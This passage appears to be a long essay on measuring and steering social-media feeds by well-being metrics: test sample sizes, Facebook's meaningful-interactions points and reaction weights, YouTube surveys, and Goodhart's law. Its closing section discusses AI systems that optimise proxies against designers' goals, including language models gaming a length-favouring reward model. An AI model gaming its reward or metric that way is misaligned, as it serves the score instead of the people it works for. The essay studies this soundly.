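The average can also move in the opposite direction from every group it covers. Suppose a platform has 80 adults for every 20 teenagers, and average life satisfaction is 7.0 for adults and 5.0 for teenagers. The overall average is 6.6. A year later both groups have gained 0.2 points, but there are now 60 adults for every 40 teenagers, so the overall average has fallen to 6.4. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox, and Stray mentions it as one reason for a company to be careful about how it divides people into groups.

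Even if a company measured every group accurately, it couldn't find a community's well-being by adding up its members' scores, because that well-being depends partly on the relationships between people. Two towns may have the same average life satisfaction even though supporters of rival parties coach the same football team in one and won't live on the same street in the other. The OECD's definition of well-being also includes the resources that will sustain it in future. If a feed takes so much advertising from a local newspaper that the paper closes, residents may be just as satisfied that year and only later discover what the council did while no reporters were covering it.

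Adding up scores also requires value judgements. One person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5, and even if everyone uses the scale the same way, somebody has to decide whether a small gain for many contented people makes up for a large loss to a few miserable ones. A plain average gives every point equal weight, whoever gains or loses it. Stray compares combining scores to the old problem in welfare economics of combining different people's utilities.

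The company also has to decide which community to measure. If it treats all users as a single community, nobody will notice what the system does to one city or one profession, and the measurement will leave out people who don't use the system. Stray treats each definition of a community as a choice about who counts, and thinks the company should state that choice before it intervenes.

### How many people a test needs

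Once a company has a measure it trusts, it still has to work out what the system caused. The obvious method is a randomised test that ends with a survey. Even if a new ranking does nothing, the two groups' averages will differ slightly by chance. To tell a real difference from a chance one, the company needs roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the effect in SD. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 per cent level, a threshold that a ranking with no effect would pass one time in 20. The extra 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists, which is called 80 per cent power.

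For an effect of 0.027 SD, the size of the fall in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the formula gives about 21,500 people per group. Researchers can reduce this number by also surveying the same people before the experiment. Most of the variation in people's feelings about the other party predates the experiment, and researchers can use the baseline answers to subtract much of it. If the baseline and final answers have a correlation of *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 36 per cent of the original, or about 7,750 people per group.

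| Effect (SD) | People per group, no baseline | People per group, baseline correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 2,300 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 7,750 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 56,500 |

If 2 per cent of users respond to a survey, a company has to invite more than a million people per group to get 21,500 completed answers, and the few who respond may not resemble the rest. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues had far fewer answers than that to their final survey, although they also used answers from an earlier round. When a study is too small, the effects that reach significance tend to be overestimates, which is another reason to treat the estimate of 0.027 as provisional.

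Harm to a minority of users is even harder to find. To detect a loss of 0.19 SD among 5 per cent of users, a company needs about 435 of those users in each group, or 8,700 people per group if it samples at random. It also has to know which users to check. If it checks 20 subgroups instead, it should expect about one false alarm even when the ranking has harmed nobody.

This arithmetic is the best support for Stray's fifth premise. Effects as small as 0.027 SD may matter across a whole population, but only large numerical studies can find them. Interviews are still better for finding rare and severe effects, such as the abuse that drove the minority out of the discussion group.

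### When one person's feed changes another's

Even a very large randomised test can give wrong results because of interference between groups. If a new ranking makes Anna calmer, she writes fewer angry posts, and her friend Ben sees fewer of them even though his group still has the old ranking.

Suppose a company's new ranking directly lowers a user's anger by 4 points on a 100-point scale. A user's anger also falls by up to 6 points, in proportion to the share of their contacts who have the new ranking. Launching it for everyone would therefore lower anger by 10 points. In a test on a random half of users, anger falls by 4 + 3 = 7 points among those with the new ranking and by 3 points among those with the old one, because half of their contacts have changed. The difference is 4 points, so the company would miss more than half of the benefit. It would get the same result if it tested the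 ranking on 1 per cent of users or on 90 per cent.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose writers who lose readers under the new ranking respond by posting more often and more crudely, so that the indirect effect raises anger by 6 points instead. The test would still show a 4-point drop in anger, but a full launch would raise anger by 2 points.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole clusters, such as towns, schools or groups of accounts that mostly interact with each other. If everyone in Anna's town gets the new ranking, the result includes her effect on Ben. This again requires a larger sample, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other and so provide less independent information. If *m* is the number of people surveyed in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clusters, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 1,000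 people in each town and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 11, so the sample rises from 21,500 people per group to roughly 237,000, in 237 towns. Surveying 100 people in each town lowers this to about 43,000 but requires 430 towns per group. If the indirect effects doubled the total effect, a quarter of these numbers would be enough.

Cluster experiments capture only the interference that stays within each cluster. Online friendships cross town boundaries, and the most influential writers have readers in many towns. A senator or a national newspaper won't adopt a gentler tone because the ranking has changed in 237 towns, as most of their readers live elsewhere. To measure how they would respond to a wider change, a company would have to randomise whole countries or language areas, and there are too few of those for a precise result.

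### Effects that take years

Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before they launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This can be too short even for the simplest metrics. When Facebook gave some users a feed closer to chronological order, the time they spent on the site had fallen by 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

Facebook removed some of the rules that push down low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active. Measuring only the first month would have led Facebook to conclude that the rules reduced activity, when their long-term effect was to increase it.

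Facebook could see the reversal because it had kept a holdout group, a random set of users whom a company exempts from a change for a long time. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to continuously run holdouts that last at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and researchers reported six years later that these users were seeing about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed. Companies have mostly used holdout groups to study activity, but they could also send the people in them a well-being survey.

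A holdout measures the combined effect of every change its users missed, so if staff made 150 changes in a year, it won't show which one caused the harm. Some people will also quit during the year. If the new feed drives away its unhappiest users, those who remain will look content, much as the discussion group looked less polarised. Holdouts don't prevent interference either, because people in them keep the old ranking but live among people who have the new one and read posts by authors who write for it. Cunningham and colleagues say the long-running chronological groups measured effects on viewers but not on the people who write posts.

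Researchers outside the companies know little about how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts once the change ends. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) finds little or no published work on either question. It describes POPROX, a research platform that emails people personalised news and surveys them every week, rotating the questions over five weeks so that volunteers don't tire of them. This should help researchers measure effects on individual readers, though a newsletter has no feed of friends through which a change to one reader's recommendations could affect another reader.

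Few product teams will wait a year for every decision, so they look for short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes. Stray considers it critical to choose short-term metrics that people think drive the long-term ones. A company might use past holdouts to learn how changes in a short-term metric, such as the share of posts that users call worth their time, relate to life satisfaction a year later. It could then test a new ranking for two weeks and use the change in that metric to predict the effect on life satisfaction after a year.

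The prediction holds only if the new ranking affects life satisfaction mainly through the stand-in, and if the old relationship still applies. A ranking might fill the feed with posts that people call worth their time but that keep them up late, and the prediction wouldn't account for the lost sleep. For Facebook's users with fewer quality rules, activity after one month pointed in the wrong direction for activity after two years, even though it seems a very natural predictor. A company therefore needs to keep running long holdouts to check its stand-ins, even after it has begun to rely on them.

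### Comparing users with non-users

Sometimes nobody can run a randomised experiment, because the company has already launched the change or won't cooperate. IEEE 7010 proposes measuring the well-being of users and non-users before and after a change, which Stray describes as a difference-in-differences design. Suppose users' average life satisfaction falls from 7.0 to 6.8 after a new ranking is introduced, while non-users' falls from 7.2 to 7.1. Non-users' satisfaction fell by 0.1 points without the ranking, perhaps because of a recession, so the ranking's estimated effect is the remaining 0.1 points of the users' 0.2-point fall.

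This design accounts for users and non-users starting from different levels, and for events such as elections or wars if they affect both groups equally. But it assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking, which nobody can observe. For example, non-users of a video app may be older than its users, and a rise in rents might hit the young harder. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, although that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to. In 2020, Stray knew of no published example of anyone applying the design to an algorithmic change in this way.

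When the aim is to protect communities, a deeper problem is that the design assumes the system doesn't affect non-users, and a society-scale system can. If a ranking makes local politics nastier, the well-being of people who have never opened the app falls too, because they live with the same council and neighbours. The calculation subtracts their loss from the users' loss as if something outside the system, such as a recession, had caused it, so if the system harmed everyone in a town equally, the estimated effect would be zero.

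## Steering a platform by a well-being metric: what was tried

Two of the largest platforms began steering by measures other than clicks and time spent long before anyone had solved these measurement problems. YouTube started using viewer satisfaction surveys around 2015, and in January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank its feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Stray reconstructed both cases, mostly from public statements, and used them to develop a process that he thought other companies could follow.

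### The five steps

One of Stray's examples is a company that hands out work to gig workers, many of whom find weekly swings in their pay a major source of anxiety. For a food-delivery company, his five steps might look like this:

1. Choose a well-being metric with the people affected. The couriers say they worry most about not knowing what they will earn next week, so the company settles on financial security.
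2. Define a proxy. The company must be able to collect the data, limit it to people the system affects and estimate it for outputs that don't exist yet. It chooses the week-to-week variation in each courier's earnings.
3. Make the proxy a performance measure for the team that runs the system.
4. Let the team decide whether to write the proxy into the objective function, so that the software offers the next job to someone having a thin week. The team may prefer a remedy outside the code, such as a guaranteed minimum payment.
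5. Keep re-evaluating the metric, in case conditions change or it causes harm of its own.

Much depends on the second step, because nobody can ask a courier how secure she would have felt if a job had gone to someone else, so the company needs a cruder number that software can predict. But a courier who earns the same inadequate amount every week scores very well on this number. In his journal paper, Stray added an earlier step, in which the company decides which community it is trying to benefit, and he asked for transparency throughout.

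The fifth step requires double-loop learning. In the first loop, which includes ordinary product tests, the company adjusts how it assigns jobs and checks whether earnings vary less. In the second, it asks whether steadier earnings are still the right goal. After a year of steadier pay, the couriers might worry more about road accidents, but a company with only the first loop would keep trying to make their pay steadier. For the second loop, the company needs information beyond the metric, since earnings data contain nothing about accidents, and somebody with the authority to change the target.

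### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook based its aim on psychology. Ginsberg and Burke (2017), in *Hard Questions*, a post on the company's site, argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. Talking to people you care about can do you good, while watching without taking part may make you feel worse. They cited an experiment, quoted in McIntyre's *Is Spending Time on Social Media Bad for Us?* (2017), in which University of Michigan students who had to read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a lower mood than those who had to post something or chat with friends. They also described a study with Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Sophos' *Facebook admits that social media can be bad for you* (2017), in which people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support, especially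 when they were talking to close friends.

This was reasonable evidence for a modest claim. The Michigan experiment measured mood on one day. The Carnegie Mellon result is a correlation, and people whose lives are improving may have more to write to their friends about. Arguing with strangers is also active use, but neither finding suggests that it benefits people.

In January 2018, Zuckerberg told his product teams to change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have meaningful social interactions. He told investors that Facebook measured these by surveying a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on or off the platform. According to Stray's reconstruction, staff then trained a model on existing data, such as users' past behaviour and the content of posts, to predict whether a given post would lead a given user to a meaningful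 interaction, and added this prediction to the formula that ranked the feed. The company thus had a well-being aim, a proxy, a team target and a change to the objective function. These cover the first four steps, except that Stray found no sign that anyone had asked users to help choose the metric.

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. He told investors that the company had already altered its video recommendations in the last quarter of 2017 to favour videos that get people talking. He estimated that this and other quality changes had cut time spent on Facebook by roughly 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day, which implies a previous total of about a billion hours a day. The estimate doesn't cover the January change to the main feed, though people often confuse the two.

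### What the leaked documents added

In 2021, newspapers began reporting on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used such documents to describe the points system with which the company scored interactions. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. The company then multiplied the score by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

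Facebook has said little publicly about how these points related to the survey panel. Staff may have used the survey answers to set the points or to check them. Either way, Facebook had replaced its aim several times before it reached the feed: well-being with active use, active use with interactions that people called meaningful, and those with comments and reshares, which a computer can count. The online publisher BuzzFeed ran a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before any multiplier.

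The documents also showed that Facebook had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. In tests in August 2018, the change reduced the time people spent on the site, but it also slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Because the company gained activity it valued in return for the lost time, its sacrifice looks smaller than Zuckerberg had suggested.

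The results for users were mixed. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were also more trustworthy. But Facebook's researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares had amplified angry voices, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

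Publishers and politicians had noticed what the formula rewarded. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, explicitly because of the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

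These witnesses weren't neutral. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has an obvious reason to blame the software. But several of them, in different countries and with different interests, each described the incentive the points would create.

### Five points for an angry face

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, followed one part of the formula through the documents. From 2017, the ranking algorithm counted each emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed stronger feeling than tapping "like". A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality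 news. The weights, in likes, changed as follows:

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Facebook had given the same extra weight to all five new reactions, not just to anger as the headline suggested. The totals support this objection. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the angry clicks would have contributed about 2 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion from "love". Across the whole site, the formula mostly rewarded affection. The harm was concentrated in political and health posts, where angry reactions were much more frequent, so a site-wide average would have hidden it.

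When Facebook set the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and that their activity on the site did not change. Staff had proposed reducing the weight in 2019, but managers rejected the idea at the last minute because they did not want to distinguish between emotions. That decision delayed the correction by at least a year, although making it earlier would probably not have reduced activity either.

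Another correction met more resistance. Part of the formula, called "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it along a chain of reshares. In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced this effect for posts about politics and health, after early tests showed that doing so limited false content. Hagey and Horwitz cite a memo by the executive who briefed Zuckerberg on a staff proposal to extend the change to other subjects. According to the memo, he was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". A metric introduced to improve well-being had become a reason to reject a change meant to reduce harm. Facebook was good at adjusting the platform to meet the metric (the first loop of learning) but barely questioned the metric itself (the second). In August 2021, Facebook announced that it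 was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

The company disputed the newspapers' interpretation more than the numbers. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to Facebook's leaders. Andy Stone, a spokesman, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, but the company's researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded outrage. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find them. Another spokeswoman confirmed that the weight of "angry" was still zero.

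### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube had begun by treating viewing time as evidence of happiness. Goodrow argued within the company for counting hours watched instead of views, reasoning that people are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. The switch reduced clicks at first, but Cunningham and colleagues note that YouTube reported a long-term increase in retention. However, viewing time is flawed evidence of well-being. Stray cites research on television which found that people with limited self-control watch more than they themselves think best, and are less happy as a result.

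Google, which owns YouTube, later acknowledged that people who watched for longer weren't necessarily having a positive experience. From about 2015, YouTube asked some viewers whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, trained a model on the replies to predict how other viewers would answer, and used the predictions in its ranking. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything below 4, so one YouTube survey offered one negative answer, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

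YouTube's term "satisfaction" covers more than these surveys. In a 2019 technical paper, its engineers divided the system's goals into engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as liking a video or leaving a rating. Many researchers would count a like as engagement. The company has also described a "social responsibility" metric without explaining what goes into it. Stray assumes that satisfaction is roughly analogous to well-being, but YouTube has never claimed to optimise for well-being, and someone can be very satisfied with a video even if staying up late to watch it was bad for them.

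The best-documented result is that demoting tabloid-style videos cut viewing time only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube measured the recovery against a holdout group, so the site's general growth can't explain it. Goodrow thought that once the gruesome videos were harder to find, people looked for more satisfying ones. That may be right, but YouTube had stopped accepting longer viewing as proof of a good experience.

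### Posts that users called bad for the world

Facebook later tried a metric closer to its effects on society, based on the surveys in which users rated posts as good or bad for the world. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*).

In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched how often people opened it, a metric known as sessions. An internal summary described the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", which had led the team to try a different approach. The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and the company approved the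 change.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over the decisions. But the summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason for weakening the first version. It doesn't show how large the fall was, so an outsider can't judge whether the company gave up a large benefit to avoid a trivial loss.

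Cunningham and colleagues report that former employees have claimed Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. They add that a company can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. The survey then makes a decision the company has already made appear to have users' backing. The users haven't chosen the goal, even if their answers are honest and the demotion is a good idea.

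### Writing a value into the ranking

The simplest way to include a value in a ranking is to add a weighted term to the score. If *E* is a post's predicted engagement and *Q* is a measure of its quality, the system can rank by *E* + *wQ*, where *w* is the weight on quality. Facebook did something like this after the 2020 election, when it temporarily gave more weight to its internal scores for the quality of news publishers. Large mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some staff asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but executives said they had always meant it to be temporary.

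The new term can also describe users instead of posts. In *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) simulated a network in which each user has an opinion *x* and each article a position *p*, both between −1 and 1. In their example of confirmation bias, the chance of a click is ½ + ½*xp*. A user with an opinion of 0.4 has a 0.5 chance of clicking on a neutral article and a 0.7 chance of clicking on the most extreme article on the same side. A system that maximises clicks will therefore always show the extreme one. Reading it pulls the user's opinion further in that direction, which makes the next click more likely.

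To counter this, the researchers had the recommender minimise a cost:

cost = −(expected clicks) + γ × (polarisation)

Polarisation here is the sum of each user's squared distance from a moderate band of opinion. If the band runs from −0.2 to 0.2, a user at 0.4 adds 0.2² = 0.04 and a user at 0.8 adds 0.6² = 0.36, nine times as much. The weight γ sets how many clicks the recommender will give up to reduce polarisation. The recommender estimates opinions from clicks because it can't observe them. In the simulations, it significantly reduced polarisation while engagement stayed high.

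This term, however, treats any strong opinion as a harm, even that of a courteous person who is right about something most people don't yet accept. Affective polarisation, or hostility between the sides, would need a different term.

A second approach is to maximise engagement subject to a cap on harm. Engineers usually solve such a problem by turning the cap into a penalty:

maximise *E* − λ*H*

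*H* is the amount of harm, such as the percentage of hostile posts, and λ (lambda) sets how much engagement is worth giving up to reduce *H* by one unit. Of the three rankings compared earlier, A had engagement of 100 with 10 per cent hostile posts, B had 97 with 6 per cent and C had 90 with 2 per cent. Moving from A to B loses 3 units of engagement and removes 4 percentage points of hostility, or 0.75 units per point. Moving from B to C loses 7 units for another 4 points, or 1.75 per point. The formula therefore selects A if λ is below 0.75, B if it is between 0.75 and 1.75, and C if it is above 1.75. A company that wants no more than 6 per cent hostile posts can start with λ at zero and raise it until the system selects B.

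For a single post, λ works like the weights in X's formula. Suppose the parking question has a score of 0.19 and a 0.02 chance that the reader will call it bad for the world. The sunset photograph has a score of 0.15 and no chance of that. The two posts tie when λ is 2, and the photograph ranks first at any higher value.

A cap and a fixed penalty that produce the same feed today can produce different feeds when the supply of posts changes. If an election doubles the supply of hostile posts that get high engagement, a company with a fixed λ will show more of them, because the engagement from each one still outweighs its penalty. A company with a fixed cap will have to raise λ and will lose engagement instead. A company can also apply the cap to the worst-affected users, whom a cap on the average would not necessarily protect. Cunningham and colleagues cite work at YouTube to reduce the unhealthy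 content seen by the 5 per cent of users most exposed to it.

The final "bad for the world" test looks like the same problem in reverse, with the limit placed on engagement. According to the newspaper, the team reduced harm as far as it could without reducing sessions. This can still improve a feed if the existing ranking causes harm that doesn't add to engagement, but it rules out any improvement that would reduce engagement even slightly.

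A penalty can also fail because of arithmetic. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook would halve a suspect post's score, which was normally enough to bury it, since the average post scored a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed.

A third approach is bridging-based ranking, which ranks posts higher when opposed groups both approve of them. Suppose 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve of one post, and 44 per cent of each approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post wins on average approval, by 45 per cent to 44. If the system instead ranks each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less, the second wins by 44 per cent to 10, and neither party's supporters can raise a post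 by numbers alone.

The evidence for promoting content that appeals to people who usually disagree comes mainly from studies of comments and corrections. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments which engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those which engaged only one side. Twitter used a similar rule to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts, and its researchers found that the chosen notes did better on helpfulness and on correcting false information. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes Sparkable, a smaller, non-profit network that promotes posts rated highly by users who have previously disagreed. The idea is less proven for ranking whole feeds. The ranker closest to it in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no significant effect on polarisation. Somebody must also decide which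 division to bridge. A post about a problem that affects only a small minority may get little approval from anyone else and so rank low.

### What staff at the platforms have learned

The industry calls most of the inputs to these formulas "non-engagement signals". They include quality scores, survey answers and settings that users choose. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, participants from several companies reported that quality and predicted engagement often conflict, particularly for political and health posts. Most platforms still give quality substantial weight. Participants generally believed that doing so keeps people coming back over the long term, even when it reduces engagement in the short term.

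Several of Facebook's internal tests had similar results. When Facebook used predicted answers to "is this post worth your time?" in ranking political content, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent over 15 days. In 2022, it added a model to predict which posts people would dismiss or dislike. Users became 3.3 per cent more likely to call posts worth their time, and the amount of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent. Nobody has shown that these changes in the feed's content and in people's opinion of it make anyone's life better.

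Companies have had much less success with broad outcomes. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2 per cent, but general well-being did not change. One participant said that "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, for example, but it will struggle to make those teenagers happier overall. This doesn't fit easily with Stray's first step, because the closer a metric is to overall well-being, the less likely a product team is to see any effect of its own work, and without a visible effect the metric can't be used to manage the team.

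Surveys are also less common in ranking than the Facebook and YouTube cases might suggest. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that platforms often use them to gauge general sentiment but not to optimise feeds directly, because the answers are noisy and frequent questions annoy people. Most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a business quarter, and many still tie employees' performance targets to engagement. The exceptions include Pinterest, which assesses new models before launch using surveys about whether content is inspiring and relevant, and Hinge, a dating app that asks users how their dates went. Pinterest's engineers explain that showing people only what engages them tends to promote clickbait, which brings limited engagement in the long run. They expected promoting highly rated content to make people both feel good and be more active. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for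 Metrics Beyond Engagement* reports that outside researchers have worked with Meta employees on an experiment that makes volunteers' Facebook feeds respond to their feedback over several months.

### The cost to the business

On this evidence, a healthier ranking doesn't have to cost a company much. Facebook lost nothing measurable when it stopped counting angry reactions, and YouTube's loss from demoting tabloid videos disappeared within three months. Stray explains why a company might expect larger losses. If an online shop adds products' carbon emissions to its ranking formula and tests the new formula on past sales, the test will show lower profits, because any move away from a profit-maximising ranking must reduce profit if nothing else changes. But shoppers may prefer the new ranking, and suppliers may start offering cleaner goods. He cites organic food, which is 22 to 35 per cent more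 profitable than conventional food even though it usually costs more to produce.

But these cases are a biased sample. Goodrow chose to tell the story of the tabloid videos, which ended well. A change that permanently reduces engagement is less likely to pass its first test, so outsiders will rarely learn what it would have done for users. The public knows about the first "bad for the world" ranking only because someone showed a newspaper the results. The 5 per cent fall in time on Facebook is the largest loss in any of these cases, and Zuckerberg accepted it when he was also trying to halt a decline in commenting. It shows that a company will accept less viewing for something it values more, which may not be users' well-being.

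### Whether anyone was better off

When Stray wrote in 2020, neither company had published an evaluation of how its changes affected people. He presumed that meaningful interactions and satisfaction had increased, but couldn't find out by how much, or whether life satisfaction or anything else had changed as a result.

A leaked document describes a 2018 survey of 100,000 people in which Facebook compared users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the survey found no difference in general well-being. A survey that large would probably have detected an effect of about 0.02 SD if the two groups were the same size, or 0.03 SD if only a tenth of the people were in the group without the new ranking. So the best-known attempt to steer a platform towards well-being had little or no average effect on the well-being of the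 users who received it. In another test that year, the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5 per cent.

The result rules out a large average harm to users as well as a large benefit, so it doesn't prove Facebook's critics right either. It also doesn't cover the effects that the Polish and Spanish parties described, because people in the holdout group read posts by the same politicians as everyone else.

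## The problems these systems share with other AI systems

Facebook wanted to improve people's well-being but ended up counting their comments. AI alignment researchers know this problem well, in which the metric a system optimises captures only part of what its engineers want. A system that learns from people can also change them, and may score better as a result. This second problem gets less attention but may matter more for feeds. Both belong to what Stray called "all the problems of large AI systems".

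### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In each, someone has a goal but can observe only a metric, and so favours whatever scores well on it.

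In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus some error. Suppose a post's score is its true value to the reader plus noise, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. The expected true value of a post that scores *m* above average is

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(noise))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a post that scores 3 above average has an expected true value only 1.5 above average. The top posts owe their high scores partly to quality and partly to luck. The company should still rank by the score, because a higher score means a better post on average.

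*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a statistician can correct each score for its noise. Suppose true values and noise are both normally distributed around zero. A newcomer's post scores 3, with noise variance equal to the variance of the true values, and a well-known author's post scores 2.5, with a quarter of that noise variance. Their expected true values are 1.5 and 2.0, so the well-known author's post should rank first.

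This correction works because huge errors almost never occur in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have a thick enough tail, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Roughly, a fairly high score is still evidence of a good post, but an enormous score is probably mostly error. The posts at the top of the feed, which are the ones people read, can then be worse than those just below them. Facebook's scores averaged a few hundred and occasionally reached a billion, so they had a thick tail, although that alone doesn't show how much of it was error.

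Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds over the usual range but not beyond it. Longer viewing may be a fair sign of enjoyment among people who watch videos for between ten minutes and an hour a day, but a sign of insomnia among people who watch for seven hours. If a company learned the relationship from moderate viewers and then maximised viewing, it would be relying on that relationship where it had no data. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle.

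In causal Goodhart, the metric and the goal are correlated, but raising the metric doesn't raise the goal. Having close friends on a site probably makes people both comment more and feel happier. A prompt urging everyone to comment will increase comments but not friendships. Autoplay, a cruder case, increases the number of videos played without anyone choosing one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained on a score that favours length will write longer answers that are no better.

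In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the metric for their own aims. A spammer who discovers that comments raise a post's rank can write "comment YES if you love your mother". If a company pays creators for each view to encourage better videos, some may buy fake views. Manheim and Garrabrant call a reward that misfires like this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

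Staff need to know which kind of failure they have, because the remedies differ. Correcting scores for noise won't stop spammers, who can adapt to the correction. A randomised test can expose causal Goodhart, because staff will see that the prompt increased comments but didn't improve survey answers. The same test may miss adversarial Goodhart, because few spammers will bother to adapt to a formula applied to only 1 per cent of users.

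### What the objective leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate metric can do harm if it covers only some of what people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a designer who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. In one example, a feed has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's overall value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the model requires the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the objective because these are easier to measure.

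Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and the system raises both measured attributes by 1 a month for as long as it can:

| Month | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
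| 7 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The objective improves every month, but the overall value improves for four months and then falls below where it started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the overall value eventually fell below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

They also proved a general result. If the objective leaves out anything the designer values, a machine that optimises it for long enough will make the designer worse off without limit, wherever it starts and whatever method it uses. The proof requires several assumptions:

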